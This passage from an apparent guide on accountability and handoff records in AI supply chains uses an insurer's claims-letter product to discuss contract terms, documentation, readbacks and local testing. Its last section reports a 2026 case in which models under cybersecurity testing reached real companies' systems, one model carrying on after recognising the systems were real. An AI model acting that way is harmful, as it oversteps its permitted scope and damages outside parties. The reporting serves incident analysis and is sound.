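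| Test model, prompt and booklets together before a change | Integrator | Integrator | Insurer | Auditor | Gap: insurer can change booklets at any time |
| Check each draft before posting | Insurer | Claims handler | Integrator | Head of claims | Gap: integrator designs the screen |
| Watch for letters that wrongly refuse a claim or shorten a deadline | Insurer | Quality staff | Claims handlers | Integrator | Insurer |
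| Look for the same error across all fifty insurers | Integrator | Integrator | Laboratory | All insurers | Gap: insurers hold the complaints |
| Approve a model change | Integrator | Integrator | Insurers | Auditor | Gap: laboratory can withdraw the old version |
| Repair a fault in the model's weights | Laboratory | Laboratory | Integrator | Integrator, which tells insurers | Laboratory |
| Switch the system off at this insurer | Insurer | Head of claims | Integrator | Integrator, auditor | Insurer |
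| Keep a record of how each letter came about | Insurer | Integrator | Laboratory | Auditor | Gap: integrator holds the prompt and logs |
| Answer a complainant and put her case right | Insurer | Complaints staff | Integrator | Integrator | Gap: insurer can correct the date, but others hold part of the explanation |

When a party is accountable for a task but lacks the control to carry it out, the contract can give it that control, make the firm that has the control accountable instead, or oblige that firm to help.

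The insurer should give the integrator its current booklets and a set of closed claims with known deadlines, so that the integrator can test the components together. It should also warn the integrator before changing a booklet, or run the test itself. To help the handler check each draft, the integrator can display the deadline from the policy beside the one in the letter. The insurer must then give the handler enough time for the check and let her hold back a letter without penalty.

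The search for errors across all the insurers depends on their reports. Each insurer could promise to report every confirmed error within, say, five working days, in a common format and without names. If one letter in 10,000 is wrong, the whole group would file only about ten reports a month.

The gap over model changes is harder to close. The integrator needs advance notice and a period in which both versions remain available. If the laboratory gives 30 days' notice and the integrator needs 20 of them for testing, the insurers have only ten days to object, so the integrator cannot keep a promise to give them 30. Moving accountability to the laboratory would not help, because the laboratory may never see the letters.

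The simplest way to fix the records row is to give the insurer control of the records. The integrator would send the insurer a copy of the prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version with each letter. If the integrator considers its prompt a trade secret, an independent custodian could hold the copies. The complaints row would then need only a deadline for the integrator to help interpret the records. The insurer should correct the policyholder's appeal date without waiting for that help.

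The matrix shows no gap in the row for switching off, since the insurer can stop posting letters. But about 100 claims letters are due each working day, and the head of claims may hesitate to stop them if staff have no other way to write them. Keeping a set of approved templates would make the decision easier.

### Contract terms that make the matrix enforceable

CoSAI does not set consequences for a firm that neglects its row. It leaves these to regulation, contracts and internal policy. The firms can attach the matrix to their contract, so that neglecting a task becomes a breach. The insurer normally has no contract with the laboratory, which means that the integrator has to obtain each promise from the laboratory, or from the cloud company that hosts the model, before passing it on. Six terms matter most:

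- Notice of model changes. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a model, widen its access to customer information or switch on new features, and that existing agreements may not require adequate notice. The clause should cover all three, state the notice in days and give the customer access for testing.
- Access to logs. The contract should list the fields that the insurer receives for each letter and how soon it receives them.
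- Cooperation in an investigation. When another firm's model is involved, Legal 500 notes, an investigation may depend on contractual rights to technical records and the vendor's help. A response time and a named contact make the right usable.
- Audit rights. The insurer's auditor needs permission to examine the integrator's prompts and test results, under a duty of confidentiality. Without that permission, the auditor can examine only what the insurer already holds.
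- Record retention after termination. The integrator should keep or hand over the records for as long as a policyholder can still bring a claim, even if the insurer has changed supplier.
- Indemnity and its cap. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often from claims by outsiders. The cap is the most that the supplier will pay.

A liability cap can leave most of a loss outside an indemnity. Suppose an insurer pays the integrator $5,000 a month and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, $60,000. If one in 100 of the 24,000 letters sent in a year gives the wrong appeal deadline, 240 policyholders receive a wrong date. If 60 of them each lose an appeal worth $4,000, the loss is $240,000, four times the cap. The insurer could ask for a higher cap on errors that the integrator knew about and did not report.

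### What large model suppliers offer

Anthropic's published *Commercial Terms* make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its use, including where a person should review them. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them independently. An integrator that buys on these terms would have to pass that warning on to the insurers. This division of responsibility fits the matrix reasonably well, because the laboratory cannot know the right appeal period, but it doesn't ensure that the policy appears on the handler's screen.

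ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a third-party summary of the version effective from June 2025, reports thirty days' notice of modifications. That appears to mean changes to the terms themselves, so the integrator would still need a separate promise about changes to the model. The summary also reports that Anthropic may suspend access without liability for doing so, which is another reason for the insurers to keep their templates.

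Buying access to a model through a cloud company can leave another gap in responsibility. Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), written for customers who used its models through Google's cloud, stated that Anthropic was not responsible for Google's platform and that changes to the platform might materially affect the customer. An integrator on such terms also needs commitments from the cloud company. Even then, a fault in how the model and the platform interact could fall outside both contracts.

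A contract may require the customer to cooperate with the supplier. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, require customers to answer the company's reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy. In an investigation of wrong deadlines, however, the insurers need information from the supplier.

The indemnities are limited. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's covers intellectual-property claims by third parties, such as a copyright owner's complaint about the training data. A policyholder who missed her appeal would have a different kind of claim. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms indemnify business customers for outputs, but exclude customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. If the integrator turned off a filter because it kept blocking letters about injuries,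 both the integrator and the insurers could lose that protection.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* also quotes Anthropic's terms, which cap liability at the greater of the amount paid and $100. The $100 figure suggests that these terms were written for individual subscribers, so an integrator should check the cap in its own agreement. Some suppliers reverse the indemnity. Replit, which sells a coding platform, requires users to cover its losses from their use of the service.

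*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, found that the terms made users liable for their inputs, while providers accepted no liability for the outputs. None of the terms explained how users could control the way an input led to liability for an output.

Using an open-weight model might not improve the integrator's position. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a licence under which the model's user assumes the risks of using it. The integrator could still offer the insurers an indemnity, but only on its own behalf, and it would have to protect the model's other contributors from any resulting claims.

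How much of this a customer can change depends on its bargaining power. According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw services at will, because they depend on each customer far less than the customer depends on them. Norhashim reports that banks, by contrast, negotiate specific terms with developers because the banks answer directly for bias and failures in their AI systems. Norhashim also notes that laws such as the Unfair Contract Terms Act limit how far a firm can shift risk by contract.

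Fifty insurers bargaining together through the integrator would probably get better terms than one insurer alone, though they might still be a small customer to a large laboratory. If the laboratory refuses a term, the integrator should leave the gap marked in the matrix and tell the insurers before they sign. The insurers can then keep more records themselves, choose a product built on another model, or try to insure the risk. Legal 500 advises checking existing cyber and professional liability policies for exclusions that mention AI.

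## Writing the handoff record

The handoff record is the set of documents and data that one firm gives the next to preserve what it knows. A contract can oblige a supplier to pass on its knowledge, but somebody has to write it down while they still have it. Once engineers change jobs and laboratories withdraw old models, nobody can rerun last year's test.

### What nobody can reconstruct later

The record should start with facts that the receiver could not discover by examining the system. For example, an integrator cannot work out by experiment which documents the laboratory trained the model on, or why an earlier design failed. Facts the integrator can measure itself, such as how long the model takes to answer, can come later.

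| What to write down | Why the receiver needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the base model it came from | The receiver can tell when the model has changed, and a base model's faults can carry over |
| Data sources and the date when collection stopped | The model may reflect rules that have since changed |
| Later tuning, with the examples used | A model tuned on old letters may repeat old deadlines |
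| Tests, with their conditions | A result holds only for the version, prompt and documents in the test |
| Known failures | The receiver can aim its checks at them |
| Rejected designs and the reasons | Otherwise somebody will try them again |
| Safeguards and their settings | From outside, a loosened filter can look the same as a strict one |
| Assumptions about use | A product tested on home insurance may fail on travel insurance |
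| Open incidents | Otherwise the receiver may treat a recurrence as a new fault |
| Who can answer questions | A post outlasts the person who holds it |

NIST covers many of the same topics in its playbook for managing AI risk, which it plans to revise. The playbook suggests that an organisation's documentation policy cover contacts, assumptions, test results, dependencies on other components and "evaluated alternative approaches".

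Firms probably skip the reasons for abandoned experiments more often than any other part of the handoff record. Suppose the integrator once gave the model each insurer's whole policy booklet instead of selected passages. The deadlines in the drafts became more accurate, but each draft took 40 seconds and claims handlers stopped waiting for it. If the record contains only the decision to drop the change, a new engineer may repeat the experiment or assume that it can never work. If the record also gives the reason, she can see that the idea would be worth trying again with a faster model.

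Test conditions matter just as much. If every test letter came from a policy with a single appeal period, a result of "98% of deadlines correct" does not show whether the system confuses 30-day and 60-day periods.

A blank field could mean that there is nothing to report, that nobody looked, or that the supplier prefers not to answer. When Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued other companies' products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, they wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent, "None found" when they found no public information, and "Not applicable" when the question didn't fit. A handoff record could borrow these labels and add "not tested" and "withheld".

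### What the existing forms hold and omit

No firm needs to invent the whole record, since several standard forms already hold parts of it.

| Form | What it holds | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, test results and limitations | The product built around the model; later changes |
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents and method of collection | How a model trained on it behaves |
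| System card | A laboratory's safety tests on a new model or product | Errors in a customer's own work, with its own prompt and documents |
| Instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, maintenance, logs | Rejected designs; open incidents |
| Documentation for integrators (AI Act, Annex XII) | Tasks, permitted uses, architecture, input limits, type and origin of the data | An explicit list of tests and failures |
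| AI bill of materials | Components, versions, licences and datasets, in machine-readable form | Reasons for decisions; some technical changes |
| CoSAI's vendor evidence list | The names of documents to request | What each document must contain |

Researchers proposed the first two forms. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets at about the same time. Both were meant to be short and public. Laboratories publish longer successors called system cards, some of which run to hundreds of pages. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares the documents that five laboratories published for their leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's documents had the most extensive safety tests, covering biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, while Anthropic's gave the most detail on risks from models that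 act on their own. An integrator would learn a good deal about catastrophic misuse from these documents but little about appeal deadlines.

The two legal forms pass between different parties. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions covering the accuracy to expect, the circumstances that could reduce it, and any changes the provider planned in advance. The claims-letter product is probably not high-risk, so the insurers would have to ask for equivalent instructions in their contract.

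Annex XII lists the minimum information that a model developer must give an integrator. It doesn't mention test results or known failures, but the Act also requires the documentation as a whole to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer could dispute how much detail that takes. The documentation duty doesn't apply to most models released under a free and open-source licence, so an integrator that downloads one may receive only a model card.

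A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. Two standards for it, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI and Dataset profiles in SPDX 3.0 record a model's versions, training details and limitations, and how its data was collected and prepared. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes its own format, objects that SPDX treats datasets as static files and cannot properly show whether a dataset was used for training or testing. Each paper promotes a different format, so an integrator should try its own data in both formats before choosing.

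*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) examined both standards in October 2025 and found no dedicated fields for several security-relevant details. These included quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model needs fewer computing resources to run, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a firm adds through later tuning. Either can change how a model behaves without changing its name. The integrator should record both in the notes if the format has no field for them.

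CoSAI's list is the easiest to use in purchasing. For model providers, it includes model cards, training data documentation, bias evaluations, a software bill of materials and the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). A firm that sells a finished AI application must also supply everything on the list that applies to the underlying components, so an insurer could ask the integrator for the laboratory's documents. But a supplier could satisfy the list with a nearly empty model card.

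For the claims letters, the integrator could attach the laboratory's system card, Annex XII documentation and bill of materials, and write the rest itself. It also needs a record from each insurer, because only the insurer knows which policies have unusual terms and when a booklet last changed.

### How complete the records are

Most research on completeness covers public documents. A paying customer may receive more privately, so the figures below indicate what an integrator can count on before negotiating.

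*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 transparency indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the evidence on the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release.

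The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the indicators changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several of them now set a higher bar. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which is good news for integrators.

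An overall score can mislead a buyer. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best documented developers, at about 80%, the same month Wan and colleagues put it joint last. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade public documents and gave 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluations. Wan and colleagues also asked about training data, labour, energy and use. An integrator would do better to look up the indicators it needs, such as whether the developer publishes a change log, a version policy and the models its own model is derived from.

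The claims-letter product is closer to those in the AI Agent Index, which covers finished products that carry out tasks using software tools. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 products available at the end of 2025. They used public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but only four companies made substantive comments. They could not find 227 of the 1,350 facts (17%), including 135 of the 240 about safety and evaluation (56%). That last share was highest, at 66%, for products that automate business tasks.

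Of the 30 products, 25 had no published results from the company's own safety tests, and only four had a system card about the product itself. Nine had published scores for task performance. An integrator's customers may therefore find it easier to learn what a product can do than how it fails. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern for the underlying models, with developers of leading models rarely reporting results on responsible AI benchmarks.

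Open models have the least complete records. Developers share millions of them on Hugging Face, a public website, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have no model card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers only models with more than 100 downloads. It used a free tool that builds a bill of materials from the contents of a model's page. The 97,940 bills it rated had a mean score of 54 out of 100 under the tool's own scoring.

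The scores behind that average differed sharply by type of field. Every file had the required fields, such as a serial number, and these alone earned 20 points. The fields drawn from model cards, such as limitations and ethical considerations, were on average 20% complete. About 39% of the files named a dataset. Nearly all had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions had any substance; the rest were placeholders. The tool may have caused some of these gaps. The score for general metadata was almost exactly 40% for every model, which looks more like a limit on what the tool can extract than a habit shared by thousands of publishers.

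Popular models are somewhat better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 widely downloaded or widely liked models and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of their cards. But the sample is small, and publishers don't agree on what to call these sections. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 cards, 97 of them for information about use. An integrator that searches for the heading "Limitations" could easily miss a warning published under another heading.

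A complete record is also a weak guide to a model's quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked the cards of 500 models by hand and ran the models on standard datasets. Models with fuller cards performed only slightly better, and the scores that developers reported often differed from the measured scores. A receiver should therefore repeat a few of the supplier's tests, even when the record is complete.

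### Why developers withhold information

Training data and methods help distinguish one developer from another, so a full account of them could help competitors. It could also help people who want to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case over training data for $1.5 billion, and a developer aware of such a settlement will hesitate to publish a list of the books it used. Disclosing known failures carries a similar risk, since a written warning can later prove that the developer knew about them.

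Security is the best reason to keep some details private. If the record contains the exact text that defeats a filter, anyone who obtains the record can use that text.

Some gaps have more ordinary causes. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time and that engineers, safety teams and communications teams often keep separate notes. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), an earlier interview study found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

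Cost does not explain all missing documentation, however. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. It assessed five summaries from other developers, some of them small open-source teams, and four passed. If a small team can write a summary, a large laboratory can afford to. The Commission could not yet fine developers when the paper appeared.

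### Tiered disclosure and the auditor

The firms can divide the record into tiers. Anyone could read the product's purpose, version history and general limitations. Customers bound by confidentiality could also read failure rates, triggers and workarounds. Only the auditor would see the training examples, the exact text of successful attacks and full incident reports.

A receiver's tier has to contain the information the receiver needs to carry out its duties. If handlers need to know which policies cause errors, that information belongs in the customers' tier, even if the training data behind the errors goes only to the auditor. Without this rule, a supplier could withhold anything embarrassing by labeling it secret.

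Showing material only to an auditor protects trade secrets but adds delay. An auditor who comes once a year might learn in November about a fault that has affected letters since January. The agreement should let the auditor tell customers what they need to do without revealing the confidential evidence. The auditor also needs to see the same file that existed at the handoff. *TAIBOM* proposes attaching digital signatures and hashes to records of training data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the code. The laboratory could give the integrator the hash at the handoff and keep the file private. The auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the file, but not that its contents were true.

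The contract should address liability by setting a higher cap on damages for errors the integrator knew about but didn't report. This gives the integrator a financial reason to record failures and pass them on.

### One entry, written badly and well

Suppose a home policy excludes water damage, but a later page restores cover when a pipe bursts. The product sometimes drafts a letter that tells a policyholder with a burst pipe that her policy does not cover the damage. The integrator knows about this and could write:

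> The model may occasionally misinterpret complex policy language. Users should review all outputs carefully.

Both sentences are reasonable and neither is of any use. A claims handler already knows that she should be careful. She needs to know which letters to worry about and what to look for. The insurer also couldn't tell from this wording whether the problem had become worse. A useful entry, with invented figures, might look like this:

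| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The draft applies an exclusion and ignores an exception that restores cover |
| Where it occurs | Model version 5.2 with prompt version 31; home policies in English |
| Test | 12 to 14 May 2026. The product drafted one letter for each of 400 closed water-damage claims, all with an exception that applied. Two claims specialists compared each draft with the policy |
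| Rate | Exception on the same page as the exclusion: 2 of 200 wrong (1%). Exception on a later page: 18 of 200 wrong (9%; 95% confidence interval about 6% to 14%) |
| Trigger | In 15 of those 18 cases, the software had retrieved the page with the exclusion but not the page with the exception |
| Workaround | Turn on the setting that retrieves both pages. With it on, 4 of 200 new claims with later-page exceptions were wrong (2%). Handlers must still check these letters against the policy |
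| Tried and rejected | A prompt instruction to list every exception. 12 of 200 drafts were still wrong, and letters grew by a page |
| Not tested | Travel and health policies; other languages; policies with several exceptions |
| Owner | Integrator's head of quality, who answers questions within one working day |
| Status | Open. The integrator told the laboratory on 20 May 2026 and will retest after any change to the model, prompt or booklet layout |

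The head of claims can now plan for these errors. If 100 of her 2,000 letters a month involve a later-page exception, she should expect about nine wrong drafts without the workaround and two with it. Checking all 100 at three minutes each would take five hours a month, which seems worthwhile to avoid wrongly refusing a burst-pipe claim. Knowing the trigger, the integrator can also start with the search software, where most of the errors came from. Asking the laboratory to retrain the model would probably have wasted months.

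The entry should state that the product wrote only one draft per claim in the test. Drafts vary between runs, so the 9% is an average over many claims, and a claim that passed in May could still fail in June.

The comparison behind an entry like this took 40 hours in total, if each specialist spent three minutes on each of the 400 drafts. The integrator can't do that for every oddity, so it should save the effort for failures that could cost a policyholder money or a legal right. For the rest, a note such as "seen three times in April, on travel policies, not tested" is enough. It takes a minute to write, and the insurer at least learns where to look.

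## Carrying out the handoff and checking that it was understood

A receiver can have a complete record and still misread it. The engineer who wrote the burst-pipe entry knows that the 2% error rate applies only with the extra retrieval setting turned on. A quality manager who skims the page might assume that 2% applies to the product as installed and leave the setting off. The two firms therefore need a procedure to catch such misreadings while the sender is still there to correct them.

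Suppose the integrator is handing the claims-letter product to one of the fifty insurers. The steps, in order, are:

1. Send the record. The integrator sends it a week or two ahead and states which versions of the model, prompt and booklets it describes. The insurer's staff read it and send back questions.
2. Hold a structured briefing. The people who built and tested the product meet the people who will use it and go through a fixed list of headings, with the most harmful failures first.
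3. Take a readback. The insurer's staff restate, in their own words, what the product does, where it fails and what they will do about it. The integrator corrects them.
4. Test on the receiver's own cases. The insurer runs the product on its own closed claims, against a pass mark that it set beforehand.
5. Run both parties in parallel. For a few weeks both firms carry out the same duty on the same letters and compare results.
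6. Sign the transfer. A named person at each firm signs a page that lists the duties that move, the date and hour, the versions, and any faults still open.
7. Fix the conditions for handing the system back. The same page sets out what would return the duties to the integrator, so the firms have to agree on this before anyone signs.

A small change doesn't need all of this. A short note, a readback by phone and a rerun of the insurer's test would probably be enough for a new line in the prompt.

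### The briefing and the readback

The best evidence for structured handoffs comes from hospitals, where the doctor going off shift briefs the next doctor on each patient. I-PASS is a fixed format for that conversation, named after the initials of its five parts. The last column of the table adapts it to the claims letters.

| Part | On the ward | For the claims letters |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which errors could cost a policyholder money or a legal right |
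| Patient summary | Why she is in hospital and her treatment so far | What the product does, its versions and its known failures |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | Open faults, with an owner and a date for each |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might go wrong, and what to do then | "If the laboratory withdraws this model version, go back to the templates" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor restates the main points and asks questions | The readback |

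Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). Each hospital collected data for six months before introducing it and six months after, covering 10,740 admissions in total. Research nurses looked for possible errors, and doctors classified them without knowing which period each case came from. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care would have avoided, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoff conversations took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

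These effects are large for an inexpensive measure, but the study compared hospitals before and after I-PASS with no control group over the same period, so any improvement from other causes would be counted as an effect of I-PASS. The researchers limited this problem by starting at different times in different hospitals and comparing the same months of the year. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which suggests that the nurses had not simply become less thorough. Still, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the readback.

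The format is most of what carries over to AI. A fixed order makes omissions easy to spot, and the contingency part forces the sender to say what the receiver should do when something fails. The numbers do not carry over, partly because a doctor who misunderstands the briefing can examine the patient, while an insurer cannot examine the laboratory's weights. Doctors also hand over patients several times a week and get better at it, whereas an insurer might take over a system like this once in several years. Finally, two doctors on a ward share an employer, but an integrator has something to sell, so its staff may be reluctant to start the briefing with the worst failures.

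The readback works only if the receiver explains what they understood. People nearly always answer yes to "Is that clear?" If the integrator instead asks what the handlers will do with a burst-pipe letter, the head of quality might answer that they will turn on the setting and stop checking those letters. The integrator can then point out that 2% of the drafts were wrong even with the setting on. Whoever will do the work should give the readback, since a manager who repeats the information perfectly may never pass it on. Writing down each correction also helps, because if one careful reader got a point wrong, the next probably will too.

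### Testing on the receiver's own cases

A readback shows that the insurer has understood the integrator's claims about the product, but those claims may not hold for this insurer. Hospitals had this problem with a model that the software company Epic supplies with its electronic patient records. The model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

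*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

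The result came from one health system, and another might have found a better one. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which accounts for some of the gap. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. That may be fair, but it supports local testing, because a hospital that relied on the published figure would not have known how much tuning the model needed.

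The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use. A later study from the University of Michigan (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the original version's apparent accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors had already begun to suspect sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

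The same mistake is easy to make with claims letters. A closed claim file usually contains the letter the handler eventually sent, including the correct deadline. If the insurer leaves that letter in the file, the product can copy the answer, and its test results will be almost perfect. The insurer has to remove everything that would not have been in the file on the day the letter was drafted.

It should also choose the claims itself, keep them separate from any it gave the integrator for testing, and include many policies with a 60-day appeal period. Checking 300 letters would probably reveal an error that affects one letter in 100, but probably not one that affects one in 10,000.

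US banking regulators have long expected something similar of banks that buy models. Under their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, banks were expected to validate their own use of vendor products even when the vendor kept the workings secret. They were also expected to obtain the vendor's test results, compare the model's output with their own outcomes, and plan for the product's withdrawal. In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They still expect banks to manage the risks of models they buy, but the new guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI. A bank that bought the claims-letter product would therefore have to rely on the regulators' general guidance about suppliers. SR 11-7 remains a sensible checklist for both banks and insurers.

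### Running in parallel, signing and handing back

A parallel run tests the receiver's people as well as the product. Suppose the integrator has been checking deadlines during a trial, and the insurer's quality staff will take over. For a month, both check the same 500 letters without seeing each other's results. At three minutes a letter, this takes each firm 25 hours.

The overlap between the integrator's and the insurer's findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both have missed. If the integrator finds 12 errors, the insurer finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. They have found 14 different errors between them, leaving perhaps one that both missed. If only 3 are the same, the estimated total rises to 40, of which they have found just 19, and the insurer is not ready to take over. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes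 that the two firms search independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Errors that are hard for both firms to find will make the estimate too low.

The signature sets when the duty transfers. Without one, the integrator may stop checking on a Friday while the insurer plans to start ten days later. The parties can sign while faults remain open, as long as the page lists who will repair each one and what the handlers should do until then.

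Conditions for handing the system back should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about them during a crisis. For example, the insurer might return the checking duty and switch to its templates if it finds two or more wrong deadlines in a monthly sample of 300 letters. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen in about 80% of months. If it were one in 10,000, a false alarm would occur in fewer than one month in 1,000. Other conditions could be the withdrawal of the model version or the loss of the insurer's trained staff.

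The integrator has to keep enough people and access to take the work back, and the contract should specify for how long. By the time it hands the work back, the insurer will know things the integrator doesn't, such as which workarounds the insurer's handlers invented, so it owes the integrator a record and a briefing in turn.

### The Irregular case

In 2026, several leading laboratories found that, during testing, they had told their models something false about where the models were working. No customer was using the systems, and the laboratories had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. But the work had passed between two organisations, and neither had checked a basic fact about it.

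Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI laboratories. It builds simulated company networks, and a model tries to break into one and find a hidden piece of information. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but machines in it could reach the internet. When the models came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

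Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. These six involved three Claude models and three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, code that a model had put on the public internet ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed anything.

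Three other laboratories were affected. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, which had also been told it had no internet access, broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. The same statement covers a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. A spokesperson for Irregular told Pardesi and Dey (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*) that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems.

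| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents |
| May | The three Gemini incidents |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
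| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal* |

The environment had therefore been open, at least some of the time, for about three months before anyone realised. The public then learned about it in stages over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Irregular, however, says it told all the affected developers in late July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason for not announcing its incidents was that its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped itself each time. That seems a weak reason, because other customers of the same tester could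 have used the information whether or not Gemini stopped itself.

### What the two firms say went wrong

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two firms and says neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own search in July. It accepts that either firm could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as they ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

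Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says that the internet access was unintentional. It blames "human oversight" for the engineers' choice of a fictional company name that, unknown to them, matched a real web address, and mentions that tests usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a London conference in November that human error and time pressure were to blame. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended".

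The accounts conflict on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic says that its three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular's post explains in detail only the scenario with the matching name. If Anthropic is right, fixing that scenario would not have been enough, and the fault was probably in how Irregular set up or connected its environments more generally.

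In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complains that Irregular's post has no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no way for outsiders to check that the repairs worked. The post also gives no total number of incidents. Woodward objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, and that Irregular offers three different explanations for the matching name without saying which applied. At least a week earlier, before Google's incidents became public, Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

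In early August, Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely. It repeated the promise in its post but gave no date. The paper does not appear to have come out by early November, when Bloomberg reported that Lahav had disclosed few technical details.

The bad setting only partly explains what the models did. Anthropic's oldest model in the group, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on regardless. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company made a similar case in a letter to Congress and later walked it back. Still, closing the connection would have kept all the models from reaching these organisations, however they behaved.

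### The question that would have exposed the mismatch

An ordinary readback might have missed the problem. If Irregular's staff believed that the isolation was in place, as Lahav's account suggests, they would have restated the setup as "no internet access". Anthropic would have agreed, and both firms would have gone ahead with the same false belief. The readback has to ask for an observation. Anthropic could have asked:

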